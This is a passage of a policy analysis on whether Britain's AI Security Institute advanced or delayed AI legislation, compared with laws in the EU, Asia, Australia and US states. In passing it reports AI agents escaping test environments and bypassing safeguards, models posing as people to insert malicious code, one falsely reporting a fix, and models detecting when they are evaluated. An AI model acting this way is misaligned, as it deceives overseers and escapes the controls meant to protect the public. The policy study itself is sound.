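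Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, much as British MPs had learned about Mythos 5.1. According to ECO, she said that the companies did send reports but that these were incomplete, partly because the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. A legal duty to report lets a regulator punish a company that stays silent, but it cannot produce information the company does not have.

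It is also unclear whether the act covers models that escape during testing, before anyone has put them on the market, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The act exempts research activities, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI could begin that month or in January. The Commission said publicly that it had only sent requests for information.

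Four months after its powers began, the Commission was not known to have ordered an evaluation of a model or fined a developer. It moved at about the same pace under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, opening its first formal case within months of the duties taking effect but imposing no fines in the first year.

American political pressure could slow it further. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". The EU faces some of the same pressure as AISI, although it can at least point to a legal obligation when it resists.

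Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter that asked EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and the removal of models from the market. Its signatories included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations, such as how much computing power a company used. More than two years after the act passed, they were asking for something like the testing capacity that Britain had built without an act.

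The EU has also obtained access to a model without using its new powers. Anthropic did not give the EU access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, but later offered the model to the bloc's cybersecurity agency. It made the offer before August, when the Commission could first have demanded access, though the approaching date may have influenced the company.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, 15 months after its AI safety institute opened. The act created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national plan for developing and using AI. It lets the government investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and give companies guidance. Companies are supposed to cooperate, but the act sets no penalties if they refuse. The act does not mention the institute, so the institute has no more power over developers than it had before.

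Japan's institute may still have benefited politically. The first national plan under the act, which the cabinet approved in December 2025, includes a commitment to strengthen the institute. But the act has so few technical requirements that the institute had little chance to contribute its knowledge of testing, so the Japanese case cannot show whether an institute leads to better rules.

South Korea went further by both codifying the role of an AI safety institute and imposing legal duties on developers. The AI Basic Act allows the science minister to run an institute and lists its tasks, including analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and working with other countries. It also requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the minister. Officials can demand documents,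 inspect a company's premises and order it to correct a violation.

However, the minister holds the power to compel, and the institute only supplies expertise. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, a small sum for a leading AI company. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024, 29 days before the National Assembly passed the act. When the institute opened, a parliamentary committee had already approved the bill, which combined many earlier proposals, some of them years old. The institute's testing therefore cannot have had much effect on the text, and South Korea is better described as having built the institute and the law at the same time.

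### Institutes without an AI law

Singapore has relied on voluntary guidance and testing tools alongside its institute.

Canada opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years. The country's main AI bill lapsed less than two months later when the prime minister suspended Parliament, so the institute can hardly have caused the bill to fail.

In November 2025, Australia announced an institute that would open in early 2026. A week later, the government set aside an earlier proposal for mandatory rules on high-risk AI in its national AI plan.

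In January 2025, India announced that a network of research institutions would act as its safety institute. Its official guidelines that November advised relying on existing laws for the time being.

Singapore and India chose voluntary methods deliberately, partly to encourage the use of AI, and not because they had tried and failed to pass a law. Australia gives the most reason to worry that an institute can replace legislation, because its government announced an institute and dropped its plans for legislation at almost the same time. But the timing does not show whether either decision led to the other.

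### American states with laws but no institute

California, New York and Illinois regulate some of the world's most advanced AI developers without a public laboratory that can test their models. They deal with the lack of expertise mainly by requiring the companies to produce information and, in some cases, to pay outsiders to check it.

California began with a temporary group of experts, whom Governor Newsom asked to report on frontier AI after he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Their report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency and proposed that independent experts evaluate models. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law by Scott Wiener, the senator who also wrote SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they apply it to new models and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They face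 fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

California's emergency office has no staff who can test a model for biological or cyber risks. SB 53 relies instead on outside researchers, journalists and competitors to read what a company has promised and point out where it fell short. This costs the state little, but it works only when the failure is visible from outside or someone inside the company reports it.

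New York's RAISE Act has similar disclosure rules and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. This is the closest any of the three states has come to building its own public capacity, though the office's task is to oversee companies and publish reports, not to run a laboratory.

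CSIS compared nine frameworks for advanced AI, including six state bills, the EU code and Anthropic's proposal. All required developers to publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. The strictest state bills failed, while those that resembled companies' existing practices became law. Industry lobbying explains some of this. Lack of expertise may also contribute, because legislators without testers can more easily copy what companies already do than judge whether it is enough.

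Compulsory outside audits have been especially contentious. New York legislators included them in an early version of the RAISE Act but removed them after fierce opposition. California legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. Instead, both laws require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois made outside audits compulsory in SB 315, which it approved in 2026, so it will be the first of the three states to find out whether there are enough competent auditors. Christoph doubts that many people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models.

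Auditors also need checking, since the companies they examine usually pay them. California has recently tried to solve this problem with two more laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, non-government bodies that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

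Under this system, California would supervise the auditors, who would examine the models. The state could therefore manage with a smaller technical staff than AISI has, but it would still need people who can recognise a careless audit. A register that accepts anyone with the right paperwork would give the public false confidence.

On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations that would go much further. Random Length News, whose account closely follows the governor's own description, reports that the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need a verified plan for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design better AI. One of the four experts who advised on the report was Rob Reich, a Stanford professor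 and former senior adviser to the American safety institute, so California is drawing on some expertise gained there.

The recommendations are not yet law, and Congress might override some state rules before California could adopt them. Adopting them would also increase the state's need for its own experts. Officials can receive a safety framework without fully understanding it, but to decide whether to shut down a model used by millions, they would have to judge conflicting technical claims within hours.

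### Which order produced binding duties sooner

Jurisdictions that legislated without waiting for an established institute were ahead on timing. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied 21 months after the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and the Commission could enforce them after 33 months. California's law took effect after 26 months and South Korea's after almost 27. New York's will take effect after 38. Britain and the US federal government, which started with institutes, had no comparable duties by early December 2026.

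The EU looks much slower when measured from the start of its own legislative process. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect more than four years after the 2021 proposal and 20 months after the political agreement that added them. California's SB 53 took effect less than two years after SB 1047 was introduced, even though the governor vetoed SB 1047. A narrow disclosure law can evidently pass much faster than an act that tries to cover most uses of AI.

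These dates do not show that institutes delay legislation, because governments that wanted binding rules were more likely to write them, and those that preferred voluntary cooperation were more likely to stop at an institute. The EU had also long regulated technology, while the US Congress has struggled to pass any technology laws. With so few cases, it is impossible to separate the effect of which came first from these differences.

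The cases also influence one another because the largest developers sell the same models everywhere. A safety framework that a company writes for California or the EU can inform testers in Britain, and a flaw that AISI finds can lead to a fix that protects Europeans. Nobody has measured how much harm each country has avoided, and even if somebody could, it would be hard to credit the result to that country's own law or institute.

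Binding duties also did not bring government testing sooner. AISI could report on Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, but the AI Office spent its first four months with full powers mostly asking questions and reading the answers. Unlike AISI, it could require those answers, but it had too few people to check many of them.

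## Whether the UK institute has led to legislation or delayed it

Britain has had an AI safety institute (AISI) since November 2023, but three years later the country still has no law that places duties on the developers of advanced AI. The stepping-stone claim is that AISI is gathering the knowledge Parliament needs to write a good law. A competing claim, the substitute claim, is that ministers can respond to calls for a law by pointing to AISI. Both could be partly true, since a minister may sincerely want evidence before legislating and later find that collecting evidence is easier than legislating.

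### The decision to wait came before the institute

In March 2023 the Conservative government decided in a white paper not to introduce an AI law for the time being. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) describes the government's approach, under which existing regulators would apply shared principles, such as safety and fairness, in their own fields. The government did not announce the taskforce that became AISI until the following month, so the institute cannot have caused the original decision. If the institute has served as a substitute for legislation, it can only have prolonged the delay.

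The same government made an early version of the stepping-stone claim in February 2024, when it said that every country would eventually need AI legislation, once people understood the risks better. AISI was supposed to provide much of that understanding.

Building the institute also took up officials' attention. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness told a House of Lords committee that much of the government's effort had gone into the institute and the Bletchley summit. But the witness's regret was about having said too little about innovation, rather than about neglecting a bill.

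By May 2024 the institute's difficulties had become an argument for legislation. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the science committee found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused and to be ready to legislate quickly.

### Labour's promise and the missing bill

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), the new government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the bills a government plans to introduce. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that legislation would make developers' voluntary agreements on testing binding and turn the institute into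 an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. Under this plan, AISI would have been a stepping stone to legislation, because the law would have taken over its agreements.

The government had still not introduced such a bill when the Library published its briefing in October 2026. However, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it the power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly to deal with illegal AI-generated content. According to Rough, ministers had not used this power. If the government could pass this measure, it could also have found time for a short bill on advanced models, so a crowded parliamentary timetable does not fully explain the delay.

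When members of Parliament asked about the institute's powers, ministers avoided the question. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, such as in a hospital or a bank. She did not mention the institute or the manifesto.

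That October, a member of the House of Lords asked about giving binding regulatory functions to the AI Security Institute. In her reply, Baroness Lloyd of Effra neither confirmed nor ruled out new functions. She described the institute's research, listed areas of law that already apply to AI, such as data protection and equality, and said that existing regulators should oversee most systems at the point of use.

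Regulation at the point of use does not do what the manifesto promised, because a health regulator can check how a hospital uses a chatbot but cannot examine a new model before its developer releases it. Both ministers referred only to "most" systems, which left room to treat the most powerful ones differently, but neither explained how.

In 2026 ministers relied more openly on AISI's work. *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a parliamentary record republished by the website Parallel Parliament, covers a January debate about AI that would surpass human intelligence. The minister said that close collaboration with developers had let AISI test more than 30 models, "and we think this is the best way to proceed". This is the clearest support for the claim that AISI substitutes for legislation, because the minister presented voluntary testing as the preferred policy rather than as preparation for another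 one.

A Commons exchange in May was more ambiguous. According to Westminster Brief, an MP asked whether the government would change its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to address certain vulnerabilities. The minister first praised AISI's work with developers, including on Anthropic's Mythos model, then said the government had already brought data centres into the bill and would keep the matter under review.

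Ministers have also described the institute as preparation for later decisions. In an April 2026 written answer, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI's role was to build evidence "to inform government decision making". He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government wanted to build capability first, through AISI, and then regulate quickly where things went wrong.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a parliamentary letter asked the UK government whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether ministers were considering new statutory requirements. In August, Narayan said regulation was possible if voluntary testing failed.

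The access dispute over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models began a few weeks later. Diplomacy eased it by October, so Narayan could reasonably say that voluntary testing had not failed. But the government had never said what would count as failure. It could, for example, have promised to legislate after a certain number of refusals, as in the if-then plans that supporters of evidence-based policy recommend. Without such a trigger, ministers can always decide that it is too early to legislate.

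### The October 2026 measures

In October 2026 the government announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services and the computer systems they depend on. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies how AI affects society, replied that the changes put no obligation on AI developers. Better-protected services would be harder for an AI agent to attack, but AISI would be no more certain of getting a model to test.

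According to the Library briefing, the government had also announced a new team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and Computer Weekly compared the team to first responders for cyberattacks. The team would not need a statute and would mostly deal with incidents after they had begun.

On 13 October MPs questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then current staff from four large developers, and finally AISI and senior officials. The session opened a long-term inquiry by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, renamed from the Business and Trade Committee after July's departmental reorganisation. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) quotes its chair, Liam Byrne, as saying officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

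That is Byrne's summary, not the officials' wording. If the summary is fair, it counts against the stepping-stone claim, at least up to that point. AISI had been testing models for almost three years and had produced much evidence, but the government had not decided what to do with it.

### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the first report from its inquiry on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The second column of the table shows how far AISI can fill each gap with its present powers.

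| Gap the committee identified | What AISI can do without a statute |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Advise ministers |
| No statutory powers to access models | Ask developers for access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Check claims about models that developers share |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Offer advice |
| No required evidence of safety before release | Run its own tests, with the developer's consent |
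| No mandatory incident reporting | Receive voluntary reports |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Nothing |
| Weak safeguards for releases nobody can reverse | Test open-weight models and publish warnings |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Nothing |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Nothing |

AISI can partly fill some of these gaps but cannot fill others at all. Even with more money or better tests, it could not compensate an injured person or protect an employee who reports a danger. It is therefore a poor replacement for legislation, even if ministers find it a politically convenient one.

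The committee argues for statutory access because a developer that cooperates voluntarily can still withhold a new model until its release or keep quiet about an incident. It also points out that a developer need not act if it disagrees with the government about whether a model is safe. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers & Law reports that the evidence showed companies using different safety thresholds and judging for themselves whether they had met them.

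The committee accepts that most companies developing advanced models are outside British jurisdiction, which would limit any right of access under British law. But it wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a regulator separate from AISI. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would use AISI's evidence to decide which risks society should accept. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and significant changes to a system would trigger a new assessment.

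AISI would be a stepping stone in this scheme, since the committee can give it an essential job only because it already has the expertise. However, the committee's main evidence in the report's summary is recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, rather than AISI's test results. Developers had disclosed some of the best-known incidents themselves.

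Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, so ministers would find it hard to dismiss its call for a bill as an opposition tactic. A second cross-party committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already called for legislation for different reasons. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, covers problems such as discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions.

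Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, write that the human rights committee wants a dedicated AI act and a statutory body that can test systems before they go on sale and withdraw risky ones. They warn that an act would take time and that a single body for every sector might lack specialist knowledge. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November.

Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so a formal response to *Guardrails for growth* would be due in mid-January 2027. On 30 November, 10 Downing Street announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Andy Burnham will chair, and a proposed international agreement called the Manchester Compact. The agreement would cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and keeping AI away from bad actors. Burnham hopes the G20 group of large economies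 will sign it at a summit in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report.

AISI clearly contributed to this announcement. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham read passages from the institute's letter to MPs before setting out what he wanted other countries to agree. The institute will also publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. But the four points are goals for a treaty or similar agreement, not clauses in a British bill. Twelve days earlier, the business committee had warned that the search for an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

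### The bill to ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, has proposed a much stricter law, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The nonprofit ControlAI supports him, according to *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes British and American bills that seek to ban superintelligent AI. An MP's own bill rarely becomes law unless the government makes time for it.

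The government has no known position on Sobel's bill. In the January debate on superintelligence, the minister said the government prefers voluntary testing, which suggests that it would be reluctant to support a ban.

Raus objects that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition, so nobody could tell when a developer had broken the law. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, a draft whose wording may differ from Sobel's, addresses this problem by listing dangerous capabilities. These include gaining unauthorised access to computer systems independently, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technologies such as chemical weapons.

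Testers would have to apply any definition based on capabilities, and AISI already measures several of the relevant ones. But its results also show that such a definition would be hard to draft. In AISI's testing in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network, so it might meet the first condition, although few people would call it superintelligent. The law would have to specify the combination of tests and the level of performance at which the ban applies.

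### How politicians have used the institute

AISI has figured in the argument over legislation in three ways. The following count covers the prominent exchanges described above, not every mention of the institute in Parliament.

| How speakers used AISI | Occasions | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Cited its existence or work when asked about new law or powers | Written answer, October 2025; superintelligence debate, January 2026; cyber bill exchange, May 2026 | 3 |
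| Cited its assessment in support of new rules | Burnham's evidence to MPs, November 2026 | 1 |
| Cited its lack of guaranteed access in support of legislation | Science committee, May 2024; business committee, November 2026 | 2 |

Only the January minister plainly presented the institute's work as the better policy. The other two described or praised AISI but left a question about legislation open. Burnham used the institute's assessment to argue for international rules, not a domestic statute. Advocates of a British law have therefore cited AISI's weaknesses more often than its findings.

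The institute has partly chosen to stay out of the argument over legislation. According to Computer Weekly, it was careful not to present its first report on AI trends, published in December 2025, as policy recommendations. Staying out probably helps AISI keep the trust of both developers and ministers, but it also means somebody else has to turn a result about jailbreaks or cyberattacks into a proposed law.

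A minister who cites AISI may have decided against legislation for some other reason. In July 2025, Clark answered a question about the institute's powers by talking about economic benefits and existing regulators. Ministers could have given the same answer if AISI had not existed.

### Other reasons for the delay

Economic growth is probably the best-documented alternative explanation. Clark and Lloyd both began their 2025 answers with AI's benefits. Narayan started his reply to a December debate with prosperity and new investment, even though the subject was safety (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). Lloyd did much the same in June 2026, when she replied to a Lords debate in which Lord Holmes had suggested an AI bill covering all sectors and another peer had proposed that a joint committee examine it first (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

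In evidence published on the UK Parliament website, one witness called the government's public position on AI "uncritical and deregulatory" despite its manifesto commitment. The witness also pointed out that Britain had no regulator for many important uses of AI, including recruitment. AISI does not primarily test recruitment software, so its existence is little excuse for leaving recruitment unregulated. That gap suggests that ministers were reluctant to regulate AI in general, with or without an institute.

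Relations with the United States are another likely cause of the delay. In February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the AI bill to align with the Trump administration. Later that year it reported that they planned a broader bill, which would also cover copyright and take at least another year.

American policy has since strengthened the arguments both for and against legislation. A law that the US government opposes could put AISI's access at risk, but relying on American goodwill also looks less safe than it did. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that in July 2026 the science committee cited American restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models and warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology.

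Changes of leadership also interrupted the work. The May 2024 committee report appeared just before a general election, and Burnham replaced Labour's previous prime minister in July 2026. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times' view that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office. LBC reports that he told MPs he had to be persuaded to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet.

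By the end of November 2026, Burnham was treating AI as an urgent danger, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in which he said the attackers had used AI tools. He also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Tom Ough, a journalist quoted in The Week, credits both the attack and AISI's letter with changing Burnham's attitude. The two came within days of each other, so it is hard to say whether the letter would have had the same effect in a quieter month.

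### Separating cause from coincidence

Australia is a useful comparison because it shelved its plans for mandatory rules just after announcing an institute. But on 10 November 2026, the government said it would introduce compulsory safety and security requirements for frontier AI companies. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and a new regulator would enforce the rules.

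Having an institute therefore did not stop the Australian government from changing its mind. A parliamentary committee there also recommended more funding for the institute alongside the new duties, so its members evidently saw no need to choose between the two. Britain had an institute too and faced many of the same international incidents that autumn, but its government did not announce similar rules. Since both countries had institutes, having one cannot by itself explain the difference. A better-known institute with better access to models might still give ministers a stronger excuse to wait. Australia's announcement is also only a promise so far, like Labour's in 2024.

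The British government's own papers would be better evidence. Officials must have advised ministers on whether to postpone the bill in 2025. If they argued that AISI's voluntary agreements had made it less urgent, that would strongly support the claim that the institute has substituted for legislation. If the advice was mainly about growth, copyright or President Trump, the institute would look more like a convenient justification for the delay than a cause of it.

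The text of any future AI bill could help test the claim that AISI is a stepping stone to legislation. A bill that used AISI's tests to decide which models needed stricter controls would show the institute's influence, much as the two-stage review in the Medicines Act shows the influence of the earlier drug committee. A bill that merely mentioned AISI, or copied the duties it imposed from European or Californian law, would be much weaker evidence.

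It would also help to know how ministers react when developers refuse access. If successful voluntary testing has been holding back legislation, a serious failure should make legislation more likely. The refusals of early 2024 came shortly before Labour promised binding rules, but Labour was then in opposition and may have had other reasons. The refusal of September 2026 led to negotiations with Washington. A longer refusal that diplomacy did not resolve would be a much clearer test of whether Narayan meant what he said in August.

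## Objections about legitimacy and mandate, and the replies

AISI has gained influence without a law behind it. Ministers wrote to business leaders after its Mythos tests, and the prime minister read its warnings aloud to MPs. Critics object that Parliament never voted on which dangers the institute should study, that it depends on the companies it examines, and that its results can reassure people about products it has hardly looked at. A statute would answer some of these objections, but others would apply equally to a statutory body.

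### Who chooses which risks count

AISI gives no orders, but the choice of what it tests matters because its results draw ministers' attention to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, and may draw it away from harms that AISI does not test for. Public money has followed a similar pattern. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) noted that the government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade, but only £10 million to help existing regulators prepare for AI.

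A House of Lords committee complained in 2024 that the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety, according to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*. Someone turned down for a job by biased software, or cheated by a fraudster with a cloned voice, could reasonably ask why ministers and officials got to decide that their problem mattered less. On this view, an institute needs democratic authority because it sets priorities, even if it never compels anyone.

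Defenders reply that ministers answer to Parliament for AISI, as they do for every other team in their departments. MPs can question them, select committees can hear from the institute's director, and Parliament approves the money. Since testing binds nobody, a poor choice of priorities may waste money or miss a danger, but it does not take away anyone's rights. Defenders add that the alternative is to let AI companies check themselves. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, told the New York Times, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that companies could not "mark their own homework" and that checking it was a job for democratic institutions.

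Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made a broader argument in October 2026. He said that if the British state cannot control the technologies the country depends on, neither can the people it represents (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). On this view, public testing capacity makes democratic control possible.

These replies make a convincing case that a government can study a danger without a special law. Governments already research diseases and floods without one, and elected ministers have a better claim than AI companies to choose which questions to study. The replies are weaker on how accountability works in practice. Members of Parliament have never voted on whether AISI should study bias as well as bioweapons, and ministers have avoided answering their questions about its powers.

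The objection also becomes stronger as the institute gains influence. A few dozen researchers needed little authorisation to run experiments in 2024, but the government now expects AISI to publish proposed international standards. Its testing is legitimate without a statute, but Parliament should have some say over the institute's purpose.

### Whether AISI can afford to offend developers

A body that needs developers' permission to see their next model has a reason not to upset them over the current one. Even honest testers might choose questions that developers find useful, or soften an awkward finding, to keep access that they believe protects the public.

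The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) made this case after its researchers spoke to dozens of people who work on AI evaluations. Many of them thought current methods suited companies better than they suited regulators or the public. Companies tended to look first at performance and at problems that could damage their reputations. Outside testers could usually prompt a model and read its answers but could not examine its training data. The researchers compared this to testing a new drug against standards set by its manufacturer, with no regulator able to refuse approval.

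Confidentiality makes the problem harder to assess. According to a September 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, AISI's employees have signed strict non-disclosure agreements, they discuss their worries about new AI systems in private, and many want more government intervention. AISI said in 2024 that it would restrict publication of proprietary and sensitive information. Developers would be unlikely to share unreleased models without such terms, and publishing some findings would help attackers. But outsiders cannot tell whether AISI withheld something for security or to keep a company happy.

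Staff also move between AISI and the industry. The institute has hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the column says that many of its recruits took a pay cut. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, says that this recruitment helped to build trust with companies. Herbie Bradley, whom it quotes, helped to set up the institute and is now founding an AI company in San Francisco. In a 2026 letter, the Commons science committee raised a concern about a similar move by Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had taken a global lobbying role.

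Some movement of staff between AI developers and government is unavoidable. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*), so a government that refused to hire from industry would have few experts to choose from. A few people's career moves do not show that anyone softened a report, but a tester who hopes to work for a developer later has a motive to stay on good terms with it.

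AISI's publications are the best evidence against the charge of capture, meaning that it has come to serve the industry it watches. In May 2024 it published results for five models without naming them. By the summer of 2026 it was naming models in unfavourable reports. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* describes tests in which models including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed as real people to try to insert malicious code into real software. In one case the AI falsely reported that it had corrected its mistake.

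AISI also has public funding, so it depends on developers only for access, not for income. Hatheway notes that METR, which tests many of the same models, accepts free computing credits from developers.

But AISI's dependence on developers for access is a serious problem. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI a few weeks after the unflattering report. Nothing suggests that the company was retaliating, but if it had been, AISI would have had no right to demand access. The published record does not show that developers have captured the institute, but it cannot rule out quieter self-censorship, because outsiders cannot see what AISI chose not to publish.

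### The change from safety to security

When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it also announced work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate the risks of using advanced AI in defence. But she warned that "security" could become a label for superficial checks that cleared systems before they were ready.

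Khlaaf's concern was partly technical. Advanced models have weaknesses that attackers can exploit, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive information from a model trained on it. She argued that developers could not easily patch these problems, so military systems needed independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry. An institute that promotes a government's defence plans while testing the products they rely on would have a conflict of interest even if it had no ties to developers.

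The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called the new name the logical next step and said the institute's work would not change. He wanted the institute to protect people from those who would use AI against them, and argued that this would also help the economy. Supporters added that security had always been central to the institute, according to Improve the News' *UK*, a summary of the debate.

Observers disagree on whether the mandate grew or shrank. The OECD says the new name reflected a broader mandate covering both safety and security. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, says the mandate narrowed towards national security and excluded bias, discrimination and wider social harms. Rost's description better fits the government's announcement that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The founding document had listed biased outputs among the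 harms the institute might evaluate.

AISI's later work partly allays the fear that it would neglect safety. It has kept studying whether AI agents stay within their instructions, and its directors warned the prime minister in November 2026 that people could lose control of advanced systems. Both concerns go beyond the threat from hostile states and criminals. The critics were right, however, about bias and about how easily ministers could drop a whole category of harm from a public body's work without having to ask Parliament. The United States has the same weakness, and the White House changed CAISI's role even more abruptly.

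### When people mistake a test for approval

A company can truthfully say that a government institute tested its model before release, and a customer may take that to mean the government approved it. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that this belief would often be unjustified, even when the testers had done their work well. Developers can train a model on the questions testers are likely to ask. They can also change a model after the test, and small changes can have unpredictable effects or remove a safeguard, so the released version may behave quite differently from the one tested.

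A few failed attempts are also weak statistical evidence that a model lacks a capability. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack. A model that succeeded 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one case in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten failures cannot confidently rule out a success rate of up to about 26%. After 100 failures, the limit falls to about 3%. Both limits assume that the model performs as well in the test as it would in a real attack, but Rost cites research in which models detected with up to 80% accuracy that they were being evaluated.

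When AISI published its first results in May 2024, it repeated that it does not declare systems "safe", as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported. DSIT likewise presented the institute's 2025 trends report as the results of controlled tests, not an assessment of real-world risk. AISI's red team has got past the safeguards of every system it tested, so no developer has been able to advertise that its safeguards withstood the institute's testing.

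AISI could reduce false assurance from misread test results by stating in each report which version of a model it tested, how long it had, and which dangers it did not look for. Such disclaimers do less to stop politicians and commentators from treating the institute itself as a safeguard. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an August 2026 newsletter article by oliritchie, argues that AISI can only advise, in reply to people who said Britain did not need another layer of protection because AISI already provided one.

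### What model tests leave out

The Ada Lovelace Institute's most fundamental criticism is that testing a general-purpose AI model alone reveals little about whether the products built on it are safe. When regulators assess a cancer drug, they know roughly who will take it and at what dose, and they can weigh its benefits against its side effects. A general-purpose model has no such intended use. Developers can build a medical adviser, a children's toy or a debt collector on the same model, and the safety of each depends heavily on how people behave when they use it.

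The researchers therefore wanted AISI to work with regulators in each sector on tests of real products. They suggested starting with AI tools the government itself was trying out, such as Redbox, an assistant for civil servants. They also observed that existing tests were especially poor at detecting effects on minorities.

The government replies that other regulators already cover AI at the point of use. Dividing the work this way makes some sense, because some dangers come from the model itself. If a model can take over a company network, attackers could use it for that whatever product its developer intended. AISI's testing has also moved closer to realistic conditions since 2024, with studies of how much models help human users and with larger simulated networks. But the division leaves gaps where the other regulators lack staff or do not exist, as in recruitment.

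Expanding AISI would be a difficult remedy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help set requirements for private companies that test AI systems, particularly systems used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service would certify the companies that meet those requirements. They acknowledge that this would take AISI beyond its present remit and require a deliberate political decision, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. A broader remit would make the institute more useful to ordinary users of AI, but it would also give the institute more influence over markets, which would strengthen the case for asking Parliament first.

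### One analyst's ratings of AISI

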